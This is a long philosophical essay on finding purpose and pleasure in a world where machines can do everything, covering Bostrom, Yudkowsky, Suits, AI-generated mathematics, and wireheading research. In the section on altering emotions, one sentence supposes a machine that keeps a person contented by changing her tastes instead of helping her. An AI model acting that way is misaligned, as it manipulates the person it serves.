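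Bostrom's last ring is for people who feel that a purpose they made up is fake. Suppose Anna wants Ben's wishes to come true, and Ben wishes that Anna herself would climb Everest. She now has a purpose that she didn't invent and can't delegate. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer finds this "a little gimmicky", and it is when two people arrange it to have something to do. Everyday versions are more persuasive. A bride who asks her brother to speak at her wedding wants him to write the speech, even if an AI would write a funnier one. Similarly, some traditions, such as processions, continue only if people rather than robots take part in them.

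Bostrom supposes that human nature, too, becomes fully malleable, which is a bigger problem for the contrived cases than for the everyday ones. A machine could then remove Ben's wish, or make him just as happy without it. If he and Anna set the wish up as a pastime, they have little reason to refuse. But the bride would be appalled at an offer to cure her of wanting her brother's speech. Purposes of this kind therefore depend on people who care about one another's wishes and don't see them as discomforts to get rid of. They also depend on other people continuing to want the same things, so the person Behrendt describes, who has outlived the culture she loved, would find few of them.

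Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values" that urgent needs now hide, as daylight hides the stars. Honouring an ancestor or giving a life a beautiful shape might seem important once nobody is starving. He may be right, but it is hard to test a claim about values that most people can't yet see. He also briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. That deserves more attention than he gives it, because if people can live well without a purpose, losing one is less of a disaster than he suggests in the rest of the book.

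### Whether the compensation is enough

On some accounts, a life could have all of this and still lack meaning. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Bostrom accepts that, on this theory, people in his solved world would lack something essential to meaning. But they could still love and appreciate the good, with better opportunities to do so than people have today, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough. His own theory, which he calls "encompassing transcendental purpose", allows a life to be meaningful in this way.

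Hammerton thinks the theory is worth considering but complains that Bostrom never defends it systematically against its rivals. He also points out that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for a loss of meaning without explaining how to weigh one against the other. This is the more serious criticism, because a person deciding whether to live another century has to make that comparison. Enough rich experiences could make up for any loss of meaning if the two values simply add up, but not if a life needs at least some of each to be worth living.

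Hammerton adds that the book lacks a proper conclusion, and that many readers will wonder why deep redundancy should concern them now. Bostrom answers that question early on, and Hammerton wishes he had returned to that answer. Bostrom compares his extreme scenario to a particle accelerator that breaks values into their parts. The comparison is a good one because, as long as people have to build a house to have one, it is hard to tell how much of a builder's satisfaction comes from the act of building it.

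### What Fun Theory would have machines leave alone

Bostrom mostly asks what people could still value once machines can do everything, while Yudkowsky's Fun Theory focuses more on what machines should refrain from doing. *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the theory, is advice for writers and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might really want to live.

Yudkowsky advises replacing drudgery with better challenges rather than abolishing work, because making a video game easier doesn't always make it better. He allows exceptions. If a machine offers a cheap cure for cancer, people should take it, even if a researcher has happily spent twenty years looking for one, because the patients' suffering matters far more than her enjoyment. This suggests a rough rule that people should keep the problems they enjoy working on, as long as nobody suffers while they work.

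Yudkowsky also wants people to live by their own strength. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, whereas people in imagined utopias tend to press increasingly powerful buttons and understand less and less. He would let people use their own minds and bodies and any tools they know how to build, so that they grow more capable over time. Hardly anyone alive today meets this standard, since few people could make a pair of scissors from raw materials, but a very long life would make it much easier to meet. If a trade takes five years to learn, a person could learn 12 trades in 60 years and 286 in 1,430 years.

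Choices should have lasting consequences, because a series of excellent games doesn't add up to a life story. This counts against Greene's scheme of fading memories, because what a woman did in her first century would no longer mean anything to her in her fourth. But lasting consequences include lasting injuries, and someone who damages her spine at thirty might live with it for fourteen centuries. Yudkowsky would make penalties more proportionate, so that a moment's carelessness might cause a painful blister but never a lifetime in a wheelchair.

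Yudkowsky claims that a good world should have stable rules that are the same for everyone, and that no higher power should manage each person's life. For example, if a gardener's tomatoes die when she forgets to water them, then it is partly her doing when they thrive. If a machine made it rain every time she forgot, the tomatoes would thrive whatever she did, and she would have no reason to plan. But stable rules also let people fail. Yudkowsky hopes to limit the harm by choosing the rules well at the start, though no set of rules will suit every life.

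Finally, he thinks people should not have to compete with vastly superior minds. He cites the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where godlike machines make the human characters seem unnecessary. Competing with billions of other people is already discouraging. Suppose someone practises twenty skills and is equally likely to hold any rank in each. In a band of 50 people, the size he gives for ancestral groups, she has a 33 per cent chance of being the best at something. Among six billion people, her chance is about one in 300 million. Her chance is zero if the group includes a machine that is better at everything.

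People compare themselves mainly with those around them. The best singer in a village can enjoy her reputation even though there are better singers on the radio, but she would probably mind more if one of them moved in next door. Yudkowsky proposes either keeping superior machines out of the areas where people compete or changing people so that they don't mind being unnecessary. He thinks powerful AI could exist without being conscious or meddling in people's lives, in which case it would be more like part of the environment than a rival.

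### How an unused option can do harm

In standard decision theory, an extra option can't make a rational person worse off, because she can ignore it. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that this holds for real people.

Regret can make people feel worse off even when they have chosen the better option. Suppose a woman is choosing between a year at sea, which has better company by three points, and a year in the mountains, which has better scenery by two. The sea is better by one point overall. But if losses hurt twice as much as equal gains please, missing the scenery feels like losing four points, so choosing the sea feels like a net loss of one.

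Another problem is temptation, which becomes more serious the longer a person lives. Suppose a drug is so pleasant that nobody who tries it ever does anything else, and a woman who wants to avoid it has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of giving in. Her chance of never trying it is 94 per cent over sixty years, but 24 per cent over 1,430 years. Yudkowsky suggests that more dangerous options should be harder to unlock, so that by the time someone can unlock one, she understands what it is.

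His most interesting claim is that a shortcut makes a challenge feel less real even to someone who refuses it. There is a good explanation for this, though it sounds irrational. If a river can only be crossed by a ford, a woman has to wade through it to reach the other side. Once there is a bridge beside the ford, she can still wade across at the same risk, but she is now doing it because she likes to. She no longer needs to use the ford, and she can't restore that need by ignoring the bridge.

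### A utopia of games

Wading beside the bridge has become a game, according to a definition that the philosopher Bernard Suits gave in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable. Suits summed up playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts:

- a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole;
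- a set of permitted means of reaching it;
- rules that forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones;
- a player who accepts those rules because they make the activity possible.

The last part explains why a prisoner who digs a tunnel with a spoon is not playing. He uses an inefficient tool because he has no better one. He would be playing if he turned down a shovel for the sake of the challenge.

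Suits then imagined a utopia in which computers respond to people's thoughts and supply whatever they want. One inhabitant, John Striver, gets tired of leisure and takes up carpentry. Another, William Seeker, does scientific research although the computers already have the answers. Both could get what they are working towards by asking for it, so both are playing games. Suits's Grasshopper argues that games are all that would be left to do, because most other serious activities depend on something being wrong or missing.

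That last step goes too far. Listening to music and having a long conversation with a friend aren't games, and neither requires anything to be wrong. Only the brother can write the wedding speech his sister wants, so he isn't choosing an inefficient method by writing it himself. But Suits shows that Striver can still have a project in a world where everything is available on request.

Whether the project is worth having depends on what makes an achievement valuable. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes some product. Difficulty depends on effort, and competence requires the person to understand well enough how her actions bring about the result. Winning a lottery meets neither condition, but Striver's carpentry meets both if he finds it hard and knows what he is doing. Bradford argues that the product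 needn't have any value of its own, because an achievement's value comes largely from exercising the will and the intellect.

On this account, achievements keep much of their value even when machines can do everything better. A climb takes as much effort whether or not a helicopter could have made the trip. But an achievement can also be worth more because it produces something valuable, and games lack this source of worth. A surgeon and a chess player might work with equal effort and skill, but the surgeon also saves a child's life. If machines did all the surgery, more children would survive, but nobody would have the achievement of saving a child by operating.

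In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher defends a life of games as a response to this situation. He concedes that the results of games are trivial but argues that their value lies in playing them, which lets people develop skill, practise a craft and make friends. He also thinks there is an enormous range of possible games to explore. The skills and friendships would be real even if the games took place in a simulated world. This is a strong case for including games in a good life, but it is less clear that they could make up nearly all of one, since today's players usually also do something that other people need.

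The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that sport would survive in any case. If scientists understood genes and training so well that a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after two years of practice, the contest would hold no surprises. If people had artificial bodies, the richest competitor could buy the best one, and the sport would turn into an argument about what counts as an unfair advantage. Both possibilities threaten sport as a spectacle, but they matter less to the lifter herself. A weight is just as heavy when a computer has predicted that she can lift it, though she might prefer not to see the prediction.

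### A mountain with a lift

If a mountain takes eight hours to climb and a new lift reaches the top in fifteen minutes, the lift's effect on a climber depends on why she wanted to go up. The same is true if machines later arrive that can do anything.

| Her reason for climbing | After the lift opens | After machines can do anything |
|---|---|---|
| To take medicine to a hut at the top | She should take the lift | She needn't go |
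| To see the view | The lift will do | She could see it at home |
| To get fit | She still has a reason to climb | She could get fit in her sleep |
| To have climbed it | Unaffected, if taking the lift doesn't count | Unaffected |
| To climb with her brother, who has asked her to | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| To test herself where nobody can help | Weaker | Gone, unless machines stay away |

The climber who wants to have climbed the mountain fits Suits's definition. Her goal is to be at the top, she may use her legs and a rope but not the lift, and she accepts this rule because there would be no climb without it. Bradford would count her ascent as an achievement as long as it was hard. A shortcut doesn't spoil a mountain for everyone. Snowdon in Wales has had a railway to its summit since 1896, and hundreds of thousands of people still walk up each year.

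The option of taking a lift can still change the climber's day. If the path passes a station every hour, and she has a 5 per cent chance of taking the lift at each of eight stations, she has only a 66 per cent chance of finishing on foot. If she takes the lift, she may be glad of the rest, or she may wish that evening that it hadn't been there.

The climber who wants to be beyond help has a harder problem. *Book Review* discusses Bostrom's suggestion, made almost in passing, of zones where the machines don't operate and a person who falls into a crevasse really dies. The reviewer asks what should happen if she changes her mind after falling and calls for rescue. If a safe word always brings help, she was never beyond it, but if nothing does, the people who run the zone will be letting someone die while she begs them to save her.

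People with very long lives also have more to lose from real danger. A climb with a 1 per cent chance of death takes away, on average, about seven months of life from someone with 60 years left, and about 14 years from someone who can expect 1,430 more. If the second person made such a climb every ten years, her yearly risk of death would rise from 0.0007 to 0.0017, and her expected remaining life would fall to about 590 years. She might reasonably decide that the climbs are worth it, but people who expect to live for centuries will probably want most of their challenges to be difficult without being deadly.

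### Theorems that a machine has already proved

Mathematicians now face a version of William Seeker's situation. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of computing at the level of the company's ChatGPT Pro service. One manuscript contains a claimed solution to the free group factor problem, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes as open since the 1940s.

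Mathematicians have yet to confirm the major claims. Many, but not all, of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and has revised 14 others.

Suppose, though, that an AI's proof is correct, and it solves a problem a mathematician has worked on for ten years. If she wanted to be the first to solve it, she no longer can. Quanta Magazine reports that Wouter van Doorn anticipated this in October 2025. He thought he was still better at mathematics than AI, and that he should finish his projects now if he wanted them to be his own. The next month he posted progress, made without AI, on a question Paul Erdős asked in 1981.

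A mathematician who wants to understand why a theorem is true may not get much help yet from a machine's proof. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of the writer looked up one of his favourite problems in OpenAI's collection and found the paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Turning such a proof into something people can follow is real work, and for now it needs people. Machine results can also give mathematicians new material. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the company's AI-generated disproof of an Erdős conjecture, announced in May, has already inspired further work. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), hopes for "big mathematics", in which people take the creative parts and AI does most of the technical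 labour. All of this may keep mathematicians busy for years, but it depends on machines being worse than people at explaining or at having ideas, and in a post-instrumental condition they would be better at both.

Mathematicians could still find proofs for themselves. People do crosswords even though the setter knows the answers, and students prove old theorems every day. On Bradford's account, a second discovery can be as much of an achievement as the first if it is as hard and the person makes it independently. Since it adds nothing to what humanity knows, mathematicians who cared mainly about adding to that knowledge would lose their reason to continue, though those who loved the search would not.

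She does have to protect it. A climber can ignore a lift and the mountain is unchanged, but a published answer is harder to ignore. Even hearing that a conjecture is true spoils part of the search, because she no longer has to wonder whether to look for a counterexample. Yudkowsky says that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out doesn't always help them. Mathematicians who took this seriously might seal some machine proofs for a few decades, but not those that anyone needed for a practical purpose.

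Suits foresaw a darker outcome at the end of *The Grasshopper*, where the utopians come to feel that lives spent on games are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the computers. Mathematicians who rework a machine's proof wouldn't have to deceive themselves this way if they admitted they were doing it for the pleasure of finding out. But that pleasure might not satisfy someone who had hoped to add to human knowledge.

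### One temperament or many

Not everyone wants to find things out for herself. Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, writes that many of Yudkowsky's laws describe a world she would dislike. Often she just wants people to tell her things. She would like to play the flute without first learning to whittle one, and she sees nothing wrong with using what others have made, since people have always made things for one another. She may try making butter one day, but is glad she doesn't have to every time she wants scrambled eggs. If an AI could get her out of a difficulty but held back for her own good, she would resent it as she resented pointless exercises at school.

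Her best point is that in a world run by powerful machines, every remaining obstacle is there because somebody decided to leave it there, and the people it blocks will know that. A traveller kept at home by a storm, by contrast, has nobody to blame. Yudkowsky worries that a challenge feels fake when people could take a shortcut, but she thinks it may feel just as fake when somebody has withheld the shortcut for their benefit.

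Vladimir Nesov, replying to Alicorn, said that Yudkowsky never meant the laws as rules for an AI to enforce. In Nesov's view, they train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and anyone building an AI to enforce rules should give it a way to work out what those rules ought to be. This answers the charge that Yudkowsky wanted to impose his tastes, but it doesn't show that his reasons apply to everyone. One of the laws also calls for the same stable rules for all, which is hard to read as a matter of personal taste.

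Another commenter proposed that people should be free to limit their own powers temporarily, as long as nobody else imposed the limits and they could end them at a moment's notice. Alicorn was happy with that. But for Yudkowsky, being able to end a limit instantly is the kind of shortcut that makes a challenge feel unreal. A delay would be a reasonable compromise. If a climber had to ask a month in advance to reopen the lift, it would be no use to her halfway up the mountain, but she would never be stuck with her choice for more than a month.

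People could settle much of the remaining disagreement by having separate places, such as some mountains with lifts and others without. This works less well for discoveries, because the mathematician who wants to solve a problem herself needs other people to keep the answer quiet, while Alicorn would like to read it today.

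## Producing pleasure directly

If a machine solves the problem a mathematician has been working on, she could ask technicians to alter her brain so that she no longer minds. She might come to enjoy something else just as much, or feel wonderful whatever happened. Changing one brain could be much easier than arranging a world around a person's existing tastes, so anyone planning a very long life needs a reason not to change their brain instead.

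Direct manipulation of pleasure, often called wireheading, can mean giving someone the greatest pleasure her brain can produce, all the time. A milder change could raise her average level of pleasure while keeping her ups and downs, remove her capacity for boredom, or change what she enjoys. People often confuse these changes, although most objections apply only to some of them.

The table gives invented scores, from −10 to 10, for how a violin-maker would feel about four events. With her raised baseline, each score is 0.4 times the ordinary score, plus 6.

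| Event | Unaltered | Constant maximal pleasure | Raised baseline | No boredom | New taste for table legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She finishes her first violin | 6 | 10 | 8.4 | 6 | 1 |
| She finishes her hundredth to the same pattern | 1 | 10 | 6.4 | 6 | 0 |
| She carves a table leg | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| A friend falls seriously ill | −5 | 10 | 4 | −5 | −5 |

Only constant maximal pleasure makes her feel the same about everything.

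### The case for a higher baseline

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since 1995 that people should use biotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he proposes replacing pain and misery with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". A person would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but even her worst days would be pleasant. Pearce thinks preventing suffering is all that matters ethically, but a person can want a better mood without agreeing with that. He says a higher baseline needn't change a person's values or relationships.

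Decision theory gives him some support. Suppose the violin-maker can take a safe job that she would rate at 1, or a risky one with equal chances of a 6 and a −5. The risky job averages 0.5, so she takes the safe one. With her raised baseline, the safe job rates 6.4 and the risky one averages 6.2, so she still takes the safe one. Multiplying every feeling by the same positive number and adding a constant never changes which option has the highest average.

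A single scale may be too simple a model of how people feel. In *Serious Stories* (2009), Yudkowsky notes that people have separate neural circuits for positive and negative feedback. The gap between the violin-maker's feelings about her first violin and her friend's illness also shrinks from 11 points to 4.4. If she can't easily tell small differences in feeling apart, she may react too slowly to bad news. Pearce could reply that technology might also raise the top of the scale, keeping the gaps as wide as before.

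Hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to drift back towards their earlier level, makes producing pleasure directly more attractive in a long life. *Wireheading Done Right* describes this tendency as negative feedback around a set-point, the level to which a person's mood usually returns. If that is right, three hundred years of better houses and better music might leave someone hardly any happier than at the start, whereas raising the set-point could make a lasting difference.

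There is also little reason to think that the present level is ideal, since natural selection favoured whatever helped people to reproduce. Yudkowsky, who has doubts about Pearce's plan, points out that the world must contain too much pain, too little, or exactly the right amount, and neither of the last two seems likely. Bostrom and Toby Ord made a general version of this argument in 2006, which they called the reversal test. By this test, anyone who opposes raising people's moods should say whether lowering them would be an improvement, and if not, why the current level happens to be best.

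People have been wrong before about the need for pain. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Zurich once outlawed anaesthesia because the city fathers thought pain was a natural and intended punishment for sin. This shows only that confident objections can look foolish later, but some arguments for keeping misery do resemble theirs. The 2026 revision of *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 1999) quotes the Dalai Lama, who told a neuroscience congress in 2005 that he would be "the first patient" for a riskless electrode that removed negative emotions without impairing his intelligence or critical mind.

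### What treating depression already does

Doctors already change people's moods, and many patients who recover from depression say they feel like themselves again. Some people also improve their mood without medicine. In *Ureshiku Naritai*, Alicorn describes raising her own mood set-point by relabelling her moods and treating their upkeep as immensely important, though one person's account can't show how many others could do the same.

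Electrical stimulation gives a more direct test. In 2005 Helen Mayberg and colleagues implanted electrodes beneath the front of the cingulate cortex, a region involved in mood, in six people whose depression had resisted other treatment. Some patients reported sudden calm or lightness when the current came on, and four were still much better after six months. In a larger trial, published in 2017, Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues implanted electrodes in 90 patients and left the current off in a third of them. After six months, only 20 per cent of those receiving stimulation had responded, against 17 per cent of the others. About half had responded after two years, but by then everyone was receiving stimulation, so there was no comparison group.

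Researchers have since tried other targets. In 2025 a team from Cambridge and Shanghai that included Valerie Voon reported on 26 patients with electrodes reaching two connected regions, the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and the nucleus accumbens. Thirteen responded, and nine of those reached remission. This trial had no sham group either, so some of the improvement may have come from expectation or the passage of time.

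These treatments aim to restore an ordinary range of feeling, so they are evidence that a baseline can be raised, but not that constant bliss would be safe. Even a better baseline can come with a narrower range. Guy Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 669 people taking antidepressants in 2017, and 46 per cent reported some emotional blunting. Depression also blunts feeling, so the drugs may not have caused all of it, but anyone who wants Pearce's gradients has reason to ask how a treatment affects the range of feeling as well as average mood.

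### A woman with little pain or anxiety

Pearce's favourite example of a naturally high set-point is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom Abdella Habib and colleagues described in 2019. She was 66 when doctors noticed that she needed almost no pain relief after hand surgery. She scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire and often noticed a burn only when she smelled it.

The researchers found that she lacked about 8,000 letters of DNA in a stretch they named FAAH-OUT. She also carried a common variant of the neighbouring gene, FAAH. This gene makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body produces that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained unusually high levels of anandamide.

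Cameron had worked, married and raised children, so a person can evidently live a full life with very little distress. But she reported memory lapses, and her burns show how useful pain can be. She is only one woman, and a lack of anxiety isn't the same as intense pleasure. Copying her biology has been harder than the genetics might suggest. In 2012 John Huggins and colleagues tested a drug that blocked more than 96 per cent of the enzyme's activity, but it didn't relieve the pain of knee arthritis. Pearce and Joy seem right to discuss Cameron as someone to study, including for drawbacks that nobody has yet noticed.

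### The joy of discovery in a pill

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. The pill is inadequate to him because the person taking it hasn't discovered anything. He also considers a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a locked room worthless, because nobody sees them.

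He also answers the claim that people only ever act for the sake of happiness. If he takes ibuprofen while writing an essay, he does it to relieve his headache, but perhaps also so that he can finish the essay. Even if happiness follows from most of what people do, or is their most important reason for acting, it may not be their only reason.

This is a good argument about motivation, but it doesn't refute hedonism as a theory of wellbeing. A hedonist can accept that Yudkowsky wants real discoveries and still think he would be better off with the pill, just as someone can sincerely refuse an operation that would do him good. Yudkowsky's answer to the hedonist has to rely on the judgement that a life of real discoveries is better for the person who lives it than an equally pleasant life of imaginary ones. Many people share that judgement, but a hedonist will suspect that they value discovery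 only because it has usually led to pleasure.

Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument mainly counts against constant maximal pleasure and against pills that reproduce the joy of a particular achievement. Someone who feels perfect bliss whether or not her experiment works has no reason to run it, call a friend or eat lunch, unless she still has motives that don't depend on feeling. A scientist with a higher baseline of happiness still runs the experiment and still feels better when it works.

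Pearce accepts much of this. On his website, HedWeb (2026), he says that if wellbeing were uniform, feelings would no longer serve as signals, and perhaps AI that feels nothing would do that job instead. He considers this future possible but more radical than the one he proposes. Critics who object to his gradients of wellbeing by describing a person lying motionless in ecstasy are therefore criticizing a plan he does not propose.

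### Grief, and the decision to go on

Another objection to a raised baseline is that some bad feelings are appropriate. In the table, the violin-maker feels 4 when her friend falls ill, about as good as an unaltered person might feel on a pleasant afternoon. She may still cancel her plans and sit by her friend's bed. But her friend might reasonably want her to be upset, and if part of caring about someone is being hurt by what hurts them, the violin-maker has lost some of her ability to care.

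Yudkowsky's alternative in *Serious Stories* is to remove only the pain that destroys people, or to make minds harder to damage. There would still be broken legs and broken hearts, but "no broken people". He admits that this may appeal to him only because it is a smaller change, and that people who grew up in such a world might want to remove heartbreak next. He doesn't claim to know where they should stop. His proposal keeps grief while removing most of the suffering that makes Pearce's case urgent, but someone would have to decide how much pain is too much, and a heartbreak that one person survives might ruin another.

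Raising the baseline also affects the decision whether to go on living, which is especially important in a very long life. Adding 6 to every feeling leaves comparisons between ways of living unchanged, but it makes each of them 6 points better relative to death. Suppose the violin-maker has lost interest in everything and her years average −2. If a year below zero isn't worth living, she has a reason to stop. After the change, those same years average 4, and she has a reason to carry on.

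For a hedonist, the change has made her life worth living. On Williams's view, she may have no more reason to live than before, because a pleasant mood isn't a categorical desire, and her good spirits could stop her noticing that she has no such desires. In practice, mood and desire may be hard to separate. Loss of interest is one of the main symptoms of depression, and people who recover often start wanting things again. If the higher mood also brought back her desires, Williams's objection would no longer apply.

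### Life without boredom

Greene suggests that medicine could treat boredom, which would in a sense solve Elina's problem without giving her anything new to do. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) objects strongly, listing boredom with sympathy and consciousness as one of the three qualities whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future.

He doesn't want people to be bored by everything they repeat. Breathing is always the same, but a person needs it to do anything else. Thinking is also a single activity in one sense, yet it leads to endlessly different results. For activities between these two extremes, he thinks people should want novelty, by which he means something they can still learn from. Playing one level of a video game for ever ought to be boring, even if the colours change slightly each time.

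Someone who never got bored would still have a practical reason to explore, because she might find something better. Suppose her favourite game gives her 8 points of pleasure a day, and on days when she tries a new one she gets 3 fewer points on average. A better game would give her one more point every day for the rest of her life. If she expects to live another 1,430 years, or about 522,000 days, she should keep looking as long as each trial has more than about a 1 in 174,000 chance of finding it. Once the chance falls below that, she should play her favourite for the rest of her life.

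Yudkowsky finds that outcome appalling because he thinks people value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this when the essay appeared, replying that plenty of people seem happy to win in the same way year after year, and that the novelty they do seek, such as a new car, is often a sign of status. Hanson's examples fit the gardener who never tires of her routine, and they suggest that people differ in how much they would miss being able to get bored.

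A commenter in *against against boredom* argues that removing boredom would serve people's feelings and not their wellbeing, and that it is better to fill the world with interesting things. A hedonist will reject the distinction between feelings and wellbeing, and filling the world with interesting things doesn't help someone who has run out of them. But the advice is sensible while there is plenty left to discover, because boredom often makes people go looking.

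Milder changes would avoid much of the problem. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably stop pleasures from fading, so that each roast goose was as delicious as the last, without losing the urge to look for new and better things. A pianist might ask to find scales less tedious while staying just as easily bored by bad films. This would make it easier to do something she already wants to do, whereas removing all her boredom could leave her playing scales for a century.

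### Changes that nobody wants to undo

Changing what a person enjoys needn't make her life poorer. People do it slowly whenever they acquire a taste for olives or opera. Even Yudkowsky, in his 2002 essay, accepted some direct changes. He thought a person could attach the emotions that now go with food or sex to richer problems, as long as the problems stayed new to her and she enjoyed the steps as well as the solution. He was also willing to switch off the feeling that a challenge is fake because she could avoid it, which would deal with the case of the bridge beside the ford. He objected to changes that came close to self-delusion, such as making her as desperate to rescue a simulated character as a real person while she knows that nobody is in danger.

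By the time of *Changing Emotions* (2009), he was more cautious. He argues that a change that is easy to describe may be extremely hard to carry out, and gives the example of a man who wants to become a woman in brain as well as body. The man's memories, for instance, depend on the neural circuits that recorded them, and might be alien to him if those circuits changed. Several readers replied that most people who imagine such a change want something much less drastic. The memory problem would still apply to any change deep enough to alter how a person reacts to their own past.

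He warns more generally that if you make the wrong change to your emotions, "you won't want to change back". The woman who enjoys carving table legs will judge the change by her new tastes and consider it a great success. A machine designed to keep her contented could exploit this by changing her instead of helping her.

A very long life gives her more chances to make such a mistake. If she alters her emotions once every ten years, and each change has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistake that she won't want to undo, she has a 76 per cent chance of making at least one in 1,430 years. She could reduce the risk by having each change wear off after a year unless she renewed it, and by spending a month in her old state before deciding whether to renew. She could then judge each state from within the other. She still wouldn't know which set of tastes to trust, but she wouldn't keep the new one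 just because she already had it.

The warning applies to all four alterations, though not equally. Someone in constant maximal pleasure may have no motive to check anything. A person with a raised baseline can still notice that she has become careless or forgetful and be disappointed, so she has some reason to ask for an adjustment.

### Rats and patients with their own switches

The idea of wireheading comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted electrodes in the brains of 15 rats and gave each a lever that switched on a brief current. When the current was available, the four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain, spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time pressing the lever. One pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. Rats with electrodes in some other parts of the brain did whatever they could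 to avoid the stimulation.

In New Orleans, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave similar controls to patients. In 1963 he reported on two men, one with narcolepsy and one with epilepsy, who could each press three buttons connected to different parts of the brain. The first man said that septal stimulation felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, which he never reached. The button that the second man pressed most often made him irritable. He explained that it almost brought back a memory, which he kept trying to catch.

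Heath's best-known patient, B-19, pressed a button up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the researchers took it away. This was part of a 1972 attempt to make B-19, who was gay, attracted to women. The work was seriously unethical, and the science was also weak. Heath studied a few seriously ill people without proper controls, and readers have to rely heavily on his descriptions of what they felt. Alan Baumeister, who reviewed the programme in 2000, concluded that the experiments had no scientific or clinical justification.

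Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported a more informative case in 1986. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in the thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to relieve chronic pain, and it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back. Over two years she suffered attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

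Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a much calmer request in 2012. A 33-year-old man had an electrode in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As his doctors raised the voltage, he reported feeling happier, reaching 10 out of 10 at four volts. At five volts the feeling was overwhelming. The doctors chose a lower setting, and the next day he asked them to turn it up a little to make him happier over the coming weeks. They refused, because his symptoms were already under control. He was asking for something close to a raised baseline, whereas Portenoy's patient had begged to have the control taken away. The doctors' caution was understandable because the treatment was experimental, but if a treatment is safe, the fact that a patient is already happy enough is a poor reason to refuse it.

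Pearce claims in *Wirehead Hedonism*, an older version of his essay, that only depressed or deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively. That could be true, but surgeons have put such electrodes almost only in people with serious illnesses, so there is hardly anyone to compare them with.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have given strong reasons to doubt that a rat pressing a lever thousands of times must be enjoying itself enormously. They distinguish liking, the pleasure of getting something, from wanting, the pull towards getting it. They measure liking in animals by watching the animals' faces. Rats and human babies both lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and a hungry rat licks its lips more at sugar than a full one does.

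In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson destroyed most of the dopamine-producing cells that supply part of the rat brain. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube-feeding, but they still licked their lips as much as before when sugar water reached their tongues. Raising dopamine increases wanting, again with little effect on liking. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine at their synapses. The mice ran to a sweet reward faster and with fewer distractions than normal mice, but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

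Berridge and Elliot Valenstein applied this to electrodes in a 1991 experiment. When they stimulated part of the hypothalamus, rats ate eagerly. If the current had made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more when they tasted sugar. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

An animal can even want something it has only ever disliked. In 2013 Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea would follow. The rats shrank from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make them short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, before they could have learned that salt could taste good.

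In the Pearce and Joy interview, Pearce cites starving rats that wouldn't cross an electrified grid to reach food but would cross it to stimulate their brains. He raises this as a reason to think that pleasure might be more intense than people suppose. But crossing the grid only proves that the rats wanted the stimulation very badly. It doesn't show how much they liked it.

Liking has its own biology, so it may still be possible to produce real pleasure directly. In 2005, Peciña and Berridge found that injecting an opioid drug into about a cubic millimetre of the nucleus accumbens more than doubled rats' liking reactions to sugar. To make someone happy, a technician would have to reach systems like this one, not just make her keen to press the button again.

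A person's demand for more stimulation therefore doesn't settle whether it is good for her. Even a hedonist should judge the stimulation by how much pleasure it gives, not by her demand for it. Simple desire theories handle this less well, because they seem to imply that Portenoy's patient benefited each time she got the current she craved. A better desire theory would also count her wish that someone would take the control away. Objective list theories would count the lost years with her family against the device, however good it felt.

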